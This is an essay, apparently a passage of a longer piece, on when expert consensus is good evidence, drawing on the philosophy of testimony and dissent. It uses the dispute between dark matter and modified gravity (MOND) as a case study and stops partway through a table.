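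The figure of 880 to 1 also depends heavily on the experts being independent. If the listener thinks there is a 90% chance that all ten judged independently and a 10% chance that the nine followed one source, the odds fall to about 6 to 1. Nine independent experts would very rarely be wrong together, so nearly all the risk of error comes from the small chance that they weren't independent.

If experts are independent and equally accurate, only the difference between the two sides matters, so a vote of 54 to 46 would be as convincing as a vote of nine to one. Few people would accept that, and rightly, because a hundred independent experts who were each right 70% of the time would almost never split so evenly. A vote that close suggests instead that the experts are less accurate, or less independent, than the listener thought.

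### Copying, checking and sharing a method

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence that the guru is right. The same is true of a follower who adopts only 40% of the guru's beliefs, if he is no more likely to adopt the true ones than the false ones.

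A second expert's agreement counts only if she is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when he is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may have run her own experiment, or she may have listened to the first expert's reasons, thought of objections he had missed and found that those objections failed.

Other philosophers think even this undervalues agreement. *When experts disagree* (2006) rejects the general principle that an opinion must be independent to add support. Jennifer Lackey argues that people who rely on someone else's answer still add support if they have checked the answer, or at least that person's reliability. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, accepts Lackey's examples but thinks they fit a version of the principle in which an opinion adds no support only if an observer could have predicted it with certainty from the other opinion.

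In Barnett's examples, Beth takes a logic exam and gets five in six answers right, so an onlooker who sees one of her answers should be 83% sure of it. If Chad copies her blindly, his matching answer leaves the figure at 83%. If he works alone and is as good as she is, a match raises it to 96%. If he starts from her answer but checks it and corrects half of her mistakes, a match raises it to 91%.

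When scientists review or repeat one another's work, their approval counts for a lot if they would have spotted a bad result and for very little if they approve nearly everything.

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller argues that Goldman's condition fits teamwork badly. Members of a large team divide up the work and have to trust one another's results, so their views aren't independent, yet the team often reaches a better conclusion than any member could have reached alone. That seems true, and it is a reason to give the team's conclusion more weight, but not to count a team of forty as forty separate witnesses.

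People can also duplicate one another's judgments without having met. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, and one woman, Dawn, judges it by its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either one. If the millions say the chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, an onlooker should give the two answers equal odds, because the millions have all run the same test. A field in which everyone uses the same instrument or statistical model is in a similar position, even if its laboratories never talk to each other.

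Agreement between experts can be stronger evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Barnett supposes that Beth and Chad are each right five times in six but are never wrong on the same question, because each is strong where the other is weak. When they agree, they must be right. Real cases are rarely so neat, but agreement between rivals who look for each other's mistakes deserves extra weight for the same reason.

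A second report can still be useful when it relies on the same source as the first. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes a listener who thinks there is a 50% chance of a thunderstorm until a friend predicts one, which raises the figure to 68%. A second friend's prediction raises it to 82% if the friends relied on different weather reports and 76% if they relied on the same one. The second prediction still helps when both used the same report because the first friend might have passed it on wrongly.

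Pilditch and colleagues also show how quickly such calculations fail. If a third friend talks to the first two and passes on his own conclusion, the listener has to guess how well he allowed for their shared source, because she can't calculate it. Most people learn about a scientific consensus in roughly this way, from a doctor or journalist who heard about it from somebody else. So the exact odds in such examples are illustrations, and nobody should expect to calculate them for a real scientific field.

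### How an outsider can choose between experts

Goldman's main question is how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He suggests looking at five things: their arguments, how many other experts side with each, their credentials and standing, their interests, and their track records.

A novice usually can't judge experts' arguments, but she may be able to judge how they respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection while the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that this test is delicate because a well-coached speaker can sound better informed than she is. Credentials are also a form of agreement, since a university that awards a doctorate certifies that the student has mastered the methods its experts accept.

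On the influence of financial interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may also choose to study drugs that already look promising, so bias may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is too large to ignore. A bias that a whole field shares is harder for an outsider to detect, because the other experts she might consult share it.

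Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, and that a novice can often judge them even in a field she doesn't understand. Most people today can't say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right has earned some trust on questions a novice can't check.

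This advice works better for astronomy than for long-range politics, and outsiders may apply it badly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute on its merits, but doubts that judging the experts' reliability will consistently give them a better-justified view. That doubt seems strongest when two qualified specialists disagree about an open question, and weaker when nearly all specialists agree, which is when the reasons for their agreement matter most.

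### What makes a consensus trustworthy

Miller asks when shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus. Scientists might instead have agreed by luck, because of shared prejudice or misleading evidence, or because agreeing serves their interests. For example, in 1956 leading American geneticists signed a joint report on the biological effects of atomic radiation that hid their serious disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

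Miller sets three conditions that together make these other explanations unlikely:

- The scientists share standards of evidence and basic terms, so that they really agree on the same thing. A 1994 United Nations conference on population reached a consensus partly by leaving terms such as "family planning" open to different readings, and an agreement of that kind can't reflect shared knowledge.
- Different kinds of evidence all seem to support the claim, and the scientists aren't ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
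- The people who agree are socially varied, for example in their nationality, sex, employers and sources of money.

Miller defends the last condition with an imaginary consensus that secondhand smoke doesn't cause lung cancer. Population studies and laboratory studies both support it, and they share no obvious flaw. Then it emerges that tobacco companies paid for all of them. The evidence is as varied as before, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than the truth of the claim does. Critics of the condition could reply that physics made great progress while it was almost entirely male and European. Miller answers that the conditions are a matter of degree, so a less varied field deserves less trust but not none.

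The philosopher Aviezer Tucker had proposed a simpler test, that a large, varied and uncoerced group is unlikely to agree unless it has found the truth. Miller's counterexample is stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused them, although a few researchers blamed bacteria. An influential 1954 paper seemed to refute the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. These different pressures all favoured the acid theory. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself with antibiotics, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize for discovering the bacteria's role in ulcers.

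The historian of science Naomi Oreskes puts more weight on criticism. Hibbins's *Why we should trust scientific consensus* sets out her argument that a claim becomes a consensus only by surviving tough, public and continuing scrutiny. Reviewers look hard for faults, a large and varied community can examine the claim from many angles, and anyone can reopen the question when new evidence appears. Oreskes concedes that the process has flaws but thinks a false claim is very unlikely to survive it.

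In *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, the philosopher Miriam Solomon points out that this account relies on experts being trustworthy as well as knowledgeable. People who suspect that drug companies bias vaccine research aren't denying that the researchers know a lot. They need some reason to think that the scrutiny is honest, which a list of the researchers' publications doesn't give them.

Peter Vickers argues in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* that a claim is very unlikely to be overturned if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as an established fact, without hedging, and if their community is large, international and diverse. The requirement not to hedge matters because a plain "yes" doesn't show how sure a scientist is, as in Gasarch's polls on P versus NP.

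### Why a few dissenters can help

Dellsén (2021), in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, argues that a consensus with some dissent is often stronger evidence for a layperson than agreement with virtually no dissent.

If the listener is certain that the ten experts judge independently, ten yeses give odds of about 4,800 to 1, better than the 880 to 1 for nine yeses and one no. But suppose there is a 10% chance that their field punishes disagreement so severely that all ten would give the same answer whatever the truth, with yes and no equally likely. Ten yeses now give odds of only about 1.5 to 1, because such a field would always produce unanimity. If one expert openly dissents, the listener can rule out that possibility, and the odds return to 880 to 1.

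*When consensus acquits* similarly argues that the more likely a bench of judges is to be compromised, the less its unanimous verdict shows about guilt.

A dissenter makes the majority's agreement more trustworthy only if pressure to agree, had there been any, would have silenced her. If nine experts copied one source and the tenth works elsewhere, her disagreement is no evidence that the other nine reached their views independently. A critic whom an industry pays to disagree doesn't show that a field is open to dissent either. Once a listener has good reason to think that the experts are independent, each further dissenter should lower the listener's confidence in the majority.

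Demanding unanimity is also impractical. Miller imagines a hundred people who are each 95% likely to accept a claim. The chance that all of them accept it is about 0.6%, but the chance that at least ninety do is about 99%. *Should We Aim for Consensus?* adds that scientists deliberate better when the majority can't simply dismiss the minority, and that requiring near-unanimity makes their deliberation worse. A scientist who knows that her dissent will block a joint statement may feel pressure to keep quiet.

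### Theories that scientists later abandoned

Scientists have often agreed on theories that their successors gave up. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan used this record to argue against the view that successful theories must be roughly true. In a common form of the argument, as Hibbins summarises it, most theories scientists accepted in the past turned out to be false, so the ones they accept now probably are too. Chemists once thought burning objects gave off a substance called phlogiston, physicists thought light travelled through an invisible ether, and naturalists thought maggots formed spontaneously in dead flesh.

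Hibbins replies that some of these theories never had as much support as natural selection, for example, has now, that some never faced serious scrutiny, and that almost all of the rest made less successful predictions than today's theories do. He distinguishes an active consensus, which has survived such scrutiny, from a passive one, which is an assumption that most scientists happen to share.

The distinction works better for the maggots than for the ether. Nineteenth-century physicists worked hard on the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and the wave theory that came with it predicted a great deal correctly. They were wrong about the ether, but much of their physics survived, including the equations for how light behaves. Similarly, Miller notes that Newton's mechanics is strictly false, since it fails for objects moving close to the speed of light, yet engineers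 still use it for bridges and satellites.

Laudan's argument is a good reason to doubt that today's deepest explanations will survive unchanged, but a much weaker reason to doubt narrower claims that people have checked in many ways, such as that the heart pumps blood around the body.

Kyle Stanford's version, in the 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, is that scientists have often accepted a theory because it beat every rival they could think of. The theory that later replaced it was often one that nobody had thought of yet. The argument applies most strongly to claims, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, whose main support is that every alternative has failed. It applies less to claims that scientists can test directly. After Marshall gave himself a stomach infection and cured it, doctors had better evidence than the failure of other theories.

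Vickers answers both by saying that scientists have never had to give up a claim that met his standard. That is encouraging, but large, international and diverse scientific communities are fairly recent, so there has been less time for their mistakes to come to light.

### Herding

In Skeptic's *Who Should You Trust?*, the political scientist Anthony Fowler argues directly against appeals to consensus. When four out of five dentists recommend sugar-free gum, most of them have probably never read a study of chewing gum, although people imagine that each reviewed the evidence separately. The dentists attended similar lectures and go to the same conferences, and they may recommend the gum because they have heard that other dentists do. Fowler calls this herding. It is sensible for each dentist, whose time is better spent on things other than running a trial, but it can lead the whole profession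 to the wrong answer without anyone noticing.

Fowler also worries that many studies can err in the same direction. Dozens of studies have found that people who drink diet soda have worse health. But people may switch to diet soda because they are already overweight or diabetic, and those who like sweet drinks may also eat more cake. Another hundred such studies would have the same flaw, just as the radar engineers' predecessors could not have got the speed of light right by taking more readings. Journals may make this worse by preferring results that fit what their reviewers believe, and scientists who need grants and jobs have reason to avoid challenging the accepted view.

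Fowler shows how a false consensus could form and why outsiders might not notice, but not how often this happens. His main example from his own field is the belief that American voters know and care little about policy. He reports that when he challenged it, most of his critics appealed to seventy years of accepted wisdom instead of answering his evidence. He is a party to that dispute, and his critics might describe it differently.

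Agreement that results from herding can still be evidence. *When consensus acquits* distinguishes a herd that forms around early judgments from pressure that would produce the same verdict whatever the facts. The early judgments had some connection with the truth, so the herd's view does too, though it may be only about as strong as evidence as the opinions of its first few members. Agreement produced by that kind of pressure is no evidence at all.

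Fowler warns against concluding that nothing is reliable. He thinks the consensus on evolution is almost surely right, although the subject is highly political, but says people should believe it because the evidence is strong. That is fair advice for people who can assess the evidence. For everyone else, his questions are more useful, especially whether journals would have published a study that found the opposite. Geologists rejected continental drift for decades while letting its supporters publish, so a consensus can be wrong even when journals publish dissent. But if journals would have refused to publish such a study, that would be a good reason to be suspicious of the consensus.

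### Panels whose experts agreed

If agreement were a sign of accuracy, panels of experts who agreed should do better than panels who didn't. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, tested this on 40 panels with a total of 698 experts, who had estimated 586 quantities whose true values are now known. For each quantity, experts gave a middle estimate and a range they were 90% sure contained the true value.

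Cooke concluded that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. Panels whose experts agreed more tended to have less well-calibrated members but smaller percentage errors. Agreement over the ranges went with better calibration in panels that were accurate as a whole and with worse calibration in panels that were not, so it doesn't help someone who doesn't already know whether the panel is accurate.

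This is weaker evidence against consensus than it sounds, because of how Cooke measured agreement. He counted two experts as agreeing if their middle estimates were both too high or both too low. If a panel's estimates all fell within 1% of the truth, half of them above it and half below, he would have counted the panel as divided. So his measure is closer to shared error than to agreement in the usual sense, and an outsider couldn't calculate it before the answer was known. The panels were also estimating uncertain quantities, which is a different task from judging whether a well-tested claim is true.

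The study gives direct evidence that experts tend to err in the same direction. Their middle estimates fell on the same side of the truth much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. The calculation that turned nine votes into odds of 880 to 1 assumed independent errors, and that assumption failed in panels of carefully chosen specialists.

Adding experts didn't reliably help either. Averaging a panel's middle estimates was barely more accurate than picking one member's estimate at random. Across the 40 panels, the averages missed by about 23,000 times the true value because of a few enormous errors. Choosing the best-calibrated expert on each panel cut the figure to about 6 times. Cooke scored the experts' calibration and their errors on the same questions, which probably makes the chosen ones look more accurate than they are, but his advice to "look for better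 experts not bigger crowds" fits Goldman's preference for track records.

The result seems to conflict with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the crowd's forecast was clearly better than its members' forecasts. This may be partly because the tournament used the crowd's median, which one extreme estimate can't move far, while Cooke used an average.

### Consensus or convergence

In a 2025 editorial in *Science*, Holden Thorp proposed that policymakers say "convergence of evidence" instead of "scientific consensus". Science Surf's *How to consensus* quotes him explaining that scientists use "consensus" to mean that separate lines of research have led "collectively toward the same conclusion". On this view, experts agree because of the evidence, and the public should hear about that evidence. Astronomers who argue for dark matter, for example, point to several kinds of observation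 rather than to how many astronomers agree.

Saying "convergence of evidence" instead of "consensus" would have some advantages. A few dissenters can make a consensus look doubtful, but they don't weaken a convergence of evidence unless they can explain the evidence away. The change would also discourage official bodies from announcing a consensus on questions that still divide specialists. Hawks says some scientists have done this, for example, on the risks and benefits of altering viruses to make them more dangerous.

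Hawks doubts that the new phrase would be any better. Scientists who speak of convergence usually mean evidence within one small field, where researchers share teachers, funders and reviewers. Their studies can converge because the researchers share unstated assumptions. He prefers "consilience", the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell's term for agreement between quite different kinds of evidence. Charles Darwin's case for evolution is the classic example. It drew on animal breeding, geology and the geography of species, so a mistake about pigeon breeding would not have undermined the geological evidence.

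Whichever word scientists use, most outsiders can't judge whether the evidence converges, and agreement among specialists is often the only sign of convergence they have. They can't learn from a better label whether the specialists relied on several lines of evidence or one, but it is worth asking a specialist, who can usually answer.

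## Dark matter: the evidence and the rival theory of gravity

Stars, gas and whole galaxies move too fast to be held in their orbits by the gravity of the matter astronomers can see. Without some extra pull, many galaxies and clusters of galaxies would have flown apart long ago. Either they contain a lot of unseen dark matter, or gravity is stronger than the accepted laws imply. Nearly all cosmologists think dark matter exists and makes up about 85% of all matter. A small group of astronomers thinks the law of gravity is wrong instead. This dispute is hard for outsiders to judge because the critics are qualified specialists and their rival theory has made some very good predictions.

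*Why Did the Dark Matter Hypothesis Supersede Modified Gravity in the 1980s?* (Antoniou, 2025) traces the dark matter problem to 1933, when Fritz Zwicky measured the speeds of galaxies in the Coma cluster and concluded that the cluster held about 400 times as much mass as its visible galaxies. Most astronomers attributed this to errors in the data. In the 1970s, better radio telescopes could follow hydrogen gas far beyond the visible edges of spiral galaxies. The gas should have orbited more slowly further out, as the outer planets do around the Sun, but its speed stayed about the same. In 1980 Vera Rubin and her colleagues published such "flat rotation curves" for 21 galaxies.

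### How MOND works

In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND. In this theory Newton's law fails only where gravity is very weak, below an acceleration of about a₀ = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. An object accelerating from rest at that rate for a year would reach a speed of about 4 millimetres per second.

Combes (2026), in *Modified Newtonian Dynamics and galaxy clusters*, uses this form of the law, where a_N is the acceleration that Newton's law gives for the visible matter:

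a = a_N / (1 − e^(−√(a_N/a₀)))

If a_N is much larger than a₀, the denominator is almost 1 and the law gives Newton's result. If a_N is much smaller than a₀, the denominator is close to √(a_N/a₀) and the law becomes a = √(a_N × a₀).

MOND predicts a flat rotation curve where gravity is weak. A star moving at speed V in a circle of radius r accelerates towards the centre at V²/r. By Newton's law, a galaxy of mass M gives it an acceleration of GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant, so V = √(GM/r) and the speed falls with distance. Where MOND's weak-gravity form applies, the acceleration is instead √(GMa₀)/r. Setting this equal to V²/r cancels the radius and gives V⁴ = GMa₀, so the speed is the same at every distance.

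The table applies both laws to a galaxy with 100 billion times the Sun's mass, nearly all of it near the centre.

| Distance from centre (light-years) | Speed under Newton's law (km/s) | Speed under MOND (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 118 | 218 |
| 200,000 | 84 | 209 |
| 400,000 | 59 | 204 |
| 800,000 | 42 | 202 |

Dark matter can also make the curve flat. If the galaxy sits in a large halo of unseen matter, and the total mass within a given distance grows in proportion to that distance, M/r in Newton's formula stays constant and so does the speed.

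### Why physicists chose dark matter in the 1980s

Neither idea was a complete theory in 1983, and Antoniou gives three reasons why almost everyone worked on dark matter. First, dark matter could solve more problems. For example, in early computer simulations, stars in discs like the Milky Way's soon lost their orderly circular orbits, and in 1973 Jeremiah Ostriker and James Peebles showed that a massive halo would keep the discs stable. Second, it was easy to combine with established physics, because general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, didn't have to change. Third, physicists could test it separately from the motions it was meant to explain, by looking for the matter itself.

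MOND did badly on compatibility. Milgrom had changed Newton's law but had no version of general relativity to go with it, so he couldn't say how the universe should expand or how much galaxies should bend light. Particle physicists, by contrast, had theories that predicted heavy, weakly interacting particles left over from the Big Bang in roughly the quantity needed to explain dark matter.

These are good reasons for choosing a research project but weaker reasons for believing its result. Antoniou makes the same distinction, and says that dark matter later became widely accepted because of precise measurements of the cosmic microwave background and observations of the Bullet Cluster. If physicists had stopped collecting evidence in the 1980s, their agreement would have owed a lot to convenience and resembled the herding that worries critics of consensus.

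### Rotation curves and three odd galaxies

Rotation curves are the best evidence for MOND. Milgrom designed the theory to make them flat, so their flatness does not test it, but the theory also predicts their detailed shape. *What is the Evidence for Dark Matter?*, a sceptical 2004 review by the astronomer Sellwood, reports that MOND had fitted about 75 well-studied galaxies. Each fit had essentially one adjustable number, the mass of the stars for a given amount of light, though a few also required changing the galaxy's distance, by as much as a factor of two. Fits with a dark matter halo have three adjustable numbers.

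Duerr and Wolf, who are critical of MOND, accept in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (2023) that it is arguably better than the standard theory at predicting how galaxies behave. Wherever a galaxy's light has a bump or a dip, its rotation curve has one too. This is surprising if invisible matter supplies most of the gravity. Cosmologists who favour dark matter reply that exploding stars and flows of gas shape the dark matter halo as the galaxy grows, so the visible and dark matter end up related. That may be true, but it is much easier to give this explanation after seeing the curves than to calculate the curves beforehand.

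Requiring a close link between light and mass is also a risk for MOND. A different law of gravity should apply equally to all similar galaxies, whereas dark matter could be plentiful in one and missing from another. In *Distinguishing Dark Matter from Modified Gravity* (2001), Sellwood and Kosowsky listed observations that would rule out any simple change to gravity, including evidence that visible matter is a poor guide to total mass. They found none, and concluded that dark matter was "not screaming out" from the data.

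Three faint galaxies, DF2, DF4 and DF9, may now supply that evidence. Keim, van Dokkum and colleagues (2026), in *A Third Galaxy Missing Dark Matter along a Trail of Galaxies*, measured how much the speeds of DF9's stars vary, since a heavier galaxy can hold faster stars. The spread was 6.5 km/s, plus or minus about 4. DF9's stars alone should produce a spread of about 8 km/s, and a normal dark matter halo for a galaxy of its size would raise it to about 24. Measurements of DF2 and DF4 gave similar results.

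The three galaxies lie on a line of about a dozen faint ones. One explanation is that two small galaxies collided at high speed, their dark matter passed through, and the gas stayed behind and formed new galaxies without dark matter. Van Dokkum and his colleagues proposed this for the whole line in 2022, which implied that the other galaxies on it should lack dark matter too. DF9 was the first test of this prediction and matched it, although most other explanations of the line would have predicted the same.

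MOND predicts a spread in star speeds of about 18 km/s for an isolated galaxy with DF9's mass, roughly three error margins above the measurement. But DF9 has a large neighbour, and in MOND, unlike in general relativity, the pull of the surroundings weakens the extra gravity inside a small galaxy. This "external field effect" lowers the prediction by an amount that depends on how close the neighbour is.

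In October 2026 Quanta Magazine's *Triplet of ‘Ghostly’ Galaxies Hints at What Dark Matter Is — and Isn’t* (2026) described the three galaxies as trouble for alternative theories of gravity. The astronomer Stacy McGaugh, who defends MOND on his blog Triton Station, responded the next day in *Ghostly galaxies in the news* (2026). He thinks the gravity of neighbouring galaxies may have disturbed the three and that they may be slowly breaking up. If so, the speeds of their stars would not reveal their masses, and the galaxies would not be evidence for either side. The match between DF9's inferred mass and its visible stars would then be partly luck, and such luck is less likely in three galaxies than in one. The three seem to be moderate evidence against MOND, and a reliable measurement of each one's distance from its large neighbour would make the test stricter.

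### Galaxy clusters

Most of the ordinary matter in a galaxy cluster is hot gas that lies between the galaxies and shines in X-rays. Hotter gas takes more gravity to hold in, so astronomers can estimate a cluster's mass from the gas's temperature. Under Newton's law, the estimate is many times the visible mass. Cosmologists explain the difference with dark matter.

MOND explains much of the difference but not all of it. Near the centre of a cluster, gravity is about as strong as a₀ or a few times stronger, so MOND adds little to Newton's law. *Machian MOND* (2026) puts the remaining shortfall there at a factor of two to six, falling to about 15% beyond 6 million light-years from the centre.

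Combes studied 106 galaxy clusters. MOND reduced the mass needed to explain them by a factor of 4 to 10, but it still required unseen matter equal to about half the mass of the gas, concentrated near the centre. In all 56 clusters whose central gas is not cooling, the visible mass at the centre exceeded the mass MOND required. Combes attributes this to uncertain estimates of the mass of the giant central galaxy, which is under 1% of the total.

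MOND's supporters have suggested several kinds of matter that could fill the gap:

- Combes favours small, cold clouds of gas, each about as heavy as Jupiter. A cluster would need about 10¹⁷ of them, with a total mass of around 10¹⁴ Suns. Astronomers have found 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ Suns' worth of cold gas in the Perseus cluster, so at least 99.9% of what such a cluster would need remains undetected.
- Dead stars, such as neutron stars and black holes, could also supply it. *Revisiting the missing mass problem in MOND for nearby galaxy clusters* (2026) recalculates the mass of stars on the theory that large galaxies once made far more heavy stars than the Milky Way does. According to Combes, the dead stars could weigh 60% as much as the gas, which would be enough to fill the gap that she found.
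- An undiscovered type of neutrino would work too, but then MOND would need a kind of dark matter of its own.

The dead stars are the most attractive of these because they could also explain why the gas in clusters contains more heavy elements than the present stars seem able to have made. But *Exploring the dark sector through galaxy dynamics in clusters* (2026) warns that this explanation depends on the assumed mix of stars, where the dead ones lie and whether the estimates of the clusters' total mass are reliable. *Machian MOND* instead lets a₀ be larger in clusters than in galaxies. That may be right, but MOND was impressive in large part because a₀ had a single value everywhere.

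### The Bullet Cluster

The Bullet Cluster is a pair of clusters that have passed through each other. Their gas collided and slowed down, while the galaxies, which are far apart, kept going. Mass bends light, so astronomers can map a cluster's mass from the distorted images of galaxies behind it. Most of the mass lies with the galaxies, as it would if the clusters contained dark matter that had also passed through. If gas were the main source of gravity, most of the mass should lie with the gas.

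*Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND)* (2025), a review of the theory, calls the Bullet Cluster perhaps the "most iconic challenge" for MOND in clusters. It adds that the extra mass MOND needs there is typical of other clusters and centred on the galaxies. So the Bullet Cluster makes it much harder to believe that the visible matter is all there is. It doesn't show that the unseen matter is a new kind of particle, because dead stars would also have passed through the collision.

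A team led from the University of Bonn checked whether there could be enough dead stars. In *Baryonic mass budgets in the central regions of the Bullet Cluster*, Zhang, Haghi and colleagues (2026) estimated the ordinary matter around three giant galaxies in the cluster, with and without the dead stars, and compared it with the mass that MOND needs to bend light as much as the cluster does. The table gives their results for one of the three galaxies, in trillions of solar masses.

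| Distance from centre (light-years) | Ordinary matter, usual estimate | Ordinary matter with extra dead stars | Mass MOND needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 9 | 16–31 | 21 |
| 330,000 | 13 | 20–36 | 29 |
| 490,000 | 30 | 39–61 | 48 |
| 820,000 | 73 | 87–118 | 86 |

The ordinary matter is roughly enough for MOND at every distance. Under general relativity, it supplies only about 50% to 85% of the mass required within 820,000 light-years of the three centres, even with the dead stars included. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Bullet Cluster is not definitive evidence for dark matter.

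That seems fair, but the result only weakly supports MOND. The upper estimate at the centre is almost twice the lower one, so a wide range of results would have counted as agreement. Earlier maps of the cluster also gave higher masses, which would make the gap harder to fill. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established where the dead stars are. Some get a violent kick when they form and might have left the centre.

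The standard theory has a problem with the Bullet Cluster too. Simulations with dark matter rarely produce two such heavy clusters colliding so fast, and the mismatch is 2.8 sigma by one estimate. That is far below the particle physics standard for a discovery, but it deserves as much attention as a similar result against MOND would get.

### A test that a sceptic named in advance

Sellwood's 2004 review found "no really decisive evidence" for dark matter or against a change to gravity. It was more useful than most sceptical reviews because Sellwood described what might settle the matter soon, such as a measurement of the cosmic microwave background, light left over from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang.

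Before that light escaped, it filled the universe along with hot gas. Gravity pulled the gas into the denser places and the pressure of the light pushed it out again, which created sound waves. The waves appear today as slightly warmer and cooler patches in that light across the sky, and a graph of how much the temperature varies at each patch size has a series of peaks.

- The first peak comes from waves that had just had time to squeeze the gas once.
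- The second comes from smaller waves, which had squeezed the gas and let it spring back.
- The third comes from still smaller waves, which had squeezed it a second time.

If all matter is ordinary, each peak should be lower than the one before, because light leaked out of the smaller waves and weakened them. Dark matter is unaffected by the pressure of light, so it would have stayed in the dense places and pulled the gas in harder, raising the first and third peaks compared with the second.

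By 2004 astronomers had measured the third peak only roughly. Sellwood wrote that a third peak clearly higher than the second would be the strongest evidence yet for dark matter, and noted that the best-fitting dark matter model put the two peaks at about the same height.

The Planck satellite later measured all three peaks precisely. In the usual units, the first is about 5,730, the second 2,590 and the third 2,520. The third is about 3% lower than the second, so Sellwood's condition, read literally, was not met. But the condition was too strict, because the leaking light lowers the third peak even when dark matter raises it. The dark matter model had predicted second and third peaks of roughly equal height, as Planck found. With ordinary matter alone, the third peak should have been well below the second.

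MOND's supporters had made forecasts too. In 1999 McGaugh calculated the peaks expected in a universe with only ordinary matter, assuming MOND had little effect so early. He expected the first peak to be about 2.4 times as high as the second, while most dark matter models of the time gave a ratio below 2. Early measurements gave about 2.3. Cosmologists then found they could match this ratio by slightly raising their estimate of the amount of ordinary matter. McGaugh's calculation was a real success on the second peak but was wrong about the third.

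In 2021 Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a version of MOND that is compatible with relativity and fits the peaks. It contains extra fields that behave in the early universe much as dark matter would. The theory shows that the measured peaks don't rule out MOND, but Skordis and Złośnik already knew their heights when they built it. The dark matter model gave the right height for the third peak before anyone had measured it well, which is better evidence than a fit made afterwards.

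### Light elements and the growth of galaxies

In the first few minutes after the Big Bang, nuclear reactions turned most of the neutrons into helium and left a little deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The more ordinary matter there was, the less deuterium survived. Astronomers find about 2.5 deuterium atoms for every 100,000 hydrogen atoms in distant gas clouds. From this they calculate that ordinary matter makes up about a sixth of the matter the standard theory needs.

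So if dark matter exists in that quantity, most of it can't be ordinary matter such as dead stars or cold gas. That is no argument against MOND, which needs much less matter. By Combes's count, the hot gas in clusters is only about 4% of all ordinary matter, and astronomers have yet to find at least 30% of ordinary matter. The missing part could easily supply the extra mass that MOND needs in clusters. The method also predicts about three times as much lithium as astronomers find in old stars, a flaw that has nothing to do with gravity.

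The formation of galaxies is harder to explain with ordinary matter alone. When the microwave background formed, its temperature varied by only about one part in 100,000. The universe has since expanded by a factor of about 1,100, and under general relativity differences in density grow roughly in proportion to the expansion. With ordinary matter alone, some places would now be only about 1% to 3% denser than others, far too little to form galaxies. Dark matter could start clumping earlier because light didn't push it apart, and ordinary matter later fell into the clumps.

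MOND's defenders reply that stronger gravity makes matter gather faster. Sellwood cites several calculations in which stronger gravity produced something like the observed pattern of galaxies, but he considered them inconclusive because nobody then had a full theory from which to calculate how structure grows. Gallardo, Pardo and colleagues (2026), in *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope*, still list the growth of structure among the things MOND struggles to explain.

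### A disputed test between clusters

Gallardo and colleagues tried to test the law of gravity directly over distances of about 100 to 750 million light-years. They measured how fast pairs of galaxy clusters and groups fall towards each other, using the slight change that a moving cluster's hot gas makes to the temperature of the microwave background behind it.

The researchers assumed that gravity weakens with distance r as 1/rⁿ. Newton's law has n = 2, and MOND has n = 1 where gravity is very weak. The data gave n = 2.1 ± 0.3, which seemed to exclude MOND at 3.3 sigma. The researchers forecast that larger surveys could exclude it at 10 sigma.

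In October 2026, the physicist Melchiorri reran Gallardo and colleagues' published analysis in *Comment on "Test of the Gravitational Force Law on Cosmological Scales"*, got the same numbers and argued that their conclusion didn't follow. MOND's prediction for weak gravity depends on the square root of the Newtonian acceleration. Gallardo and colleagues had averaged the pull between pairs of clusters and then taken the root. Melchiorri argued that they should have taken the root for each cluster first, because MOND applies to the total pull on a cluster, nearly all of which comes from its surroundings rather than from the other cluster in the pair.

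For example, suppose that a cluster's surroundings pull it with a strength of 100, and a partner pulls in the same direction with a strength of 1 when it is far away or 4 when it is near. Under Newton's law, the near partner adds four times as much as the far one. Under MOND, we take the square root of the total pull, which rises from 10 to 10.05 with the far partner and to 10.20 with the near one. The near partner still adds four times as much, so MOND gives a curve of the same shape as Newton's. If we took the square root of the partner's pull alone, the near partner would add only twice as much, and the two laws would look different. The height of the curve can't distinguish them either, because the analysis treats it as unknown.

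With the order corrected, MOND fitted the data as well as Newton's law did in every case Melchiorri tried. The criticism looks sound, since it is mathematical and he also checked it with simulations. He adds that nobody has yet worked out what a full MOND theory predicts here, so the measurement doesn't support MOND either.

The result had more than forty authors, but they shared one calculation, so their number did not protect the result from an error in that calculation. For six months an outsider would have seen it as a strong new argument for the consensus, because it had so many authors and had appeared in a leading physics journal.

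### One assumption behind all the evidence

The lines of evidence for dark matter come from different instruments and rely on different physics.

| Evidence | What astronomers observe | What else has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation curves | Light and radio waves from moving stars and gas | The masses of stars, judged from their light |
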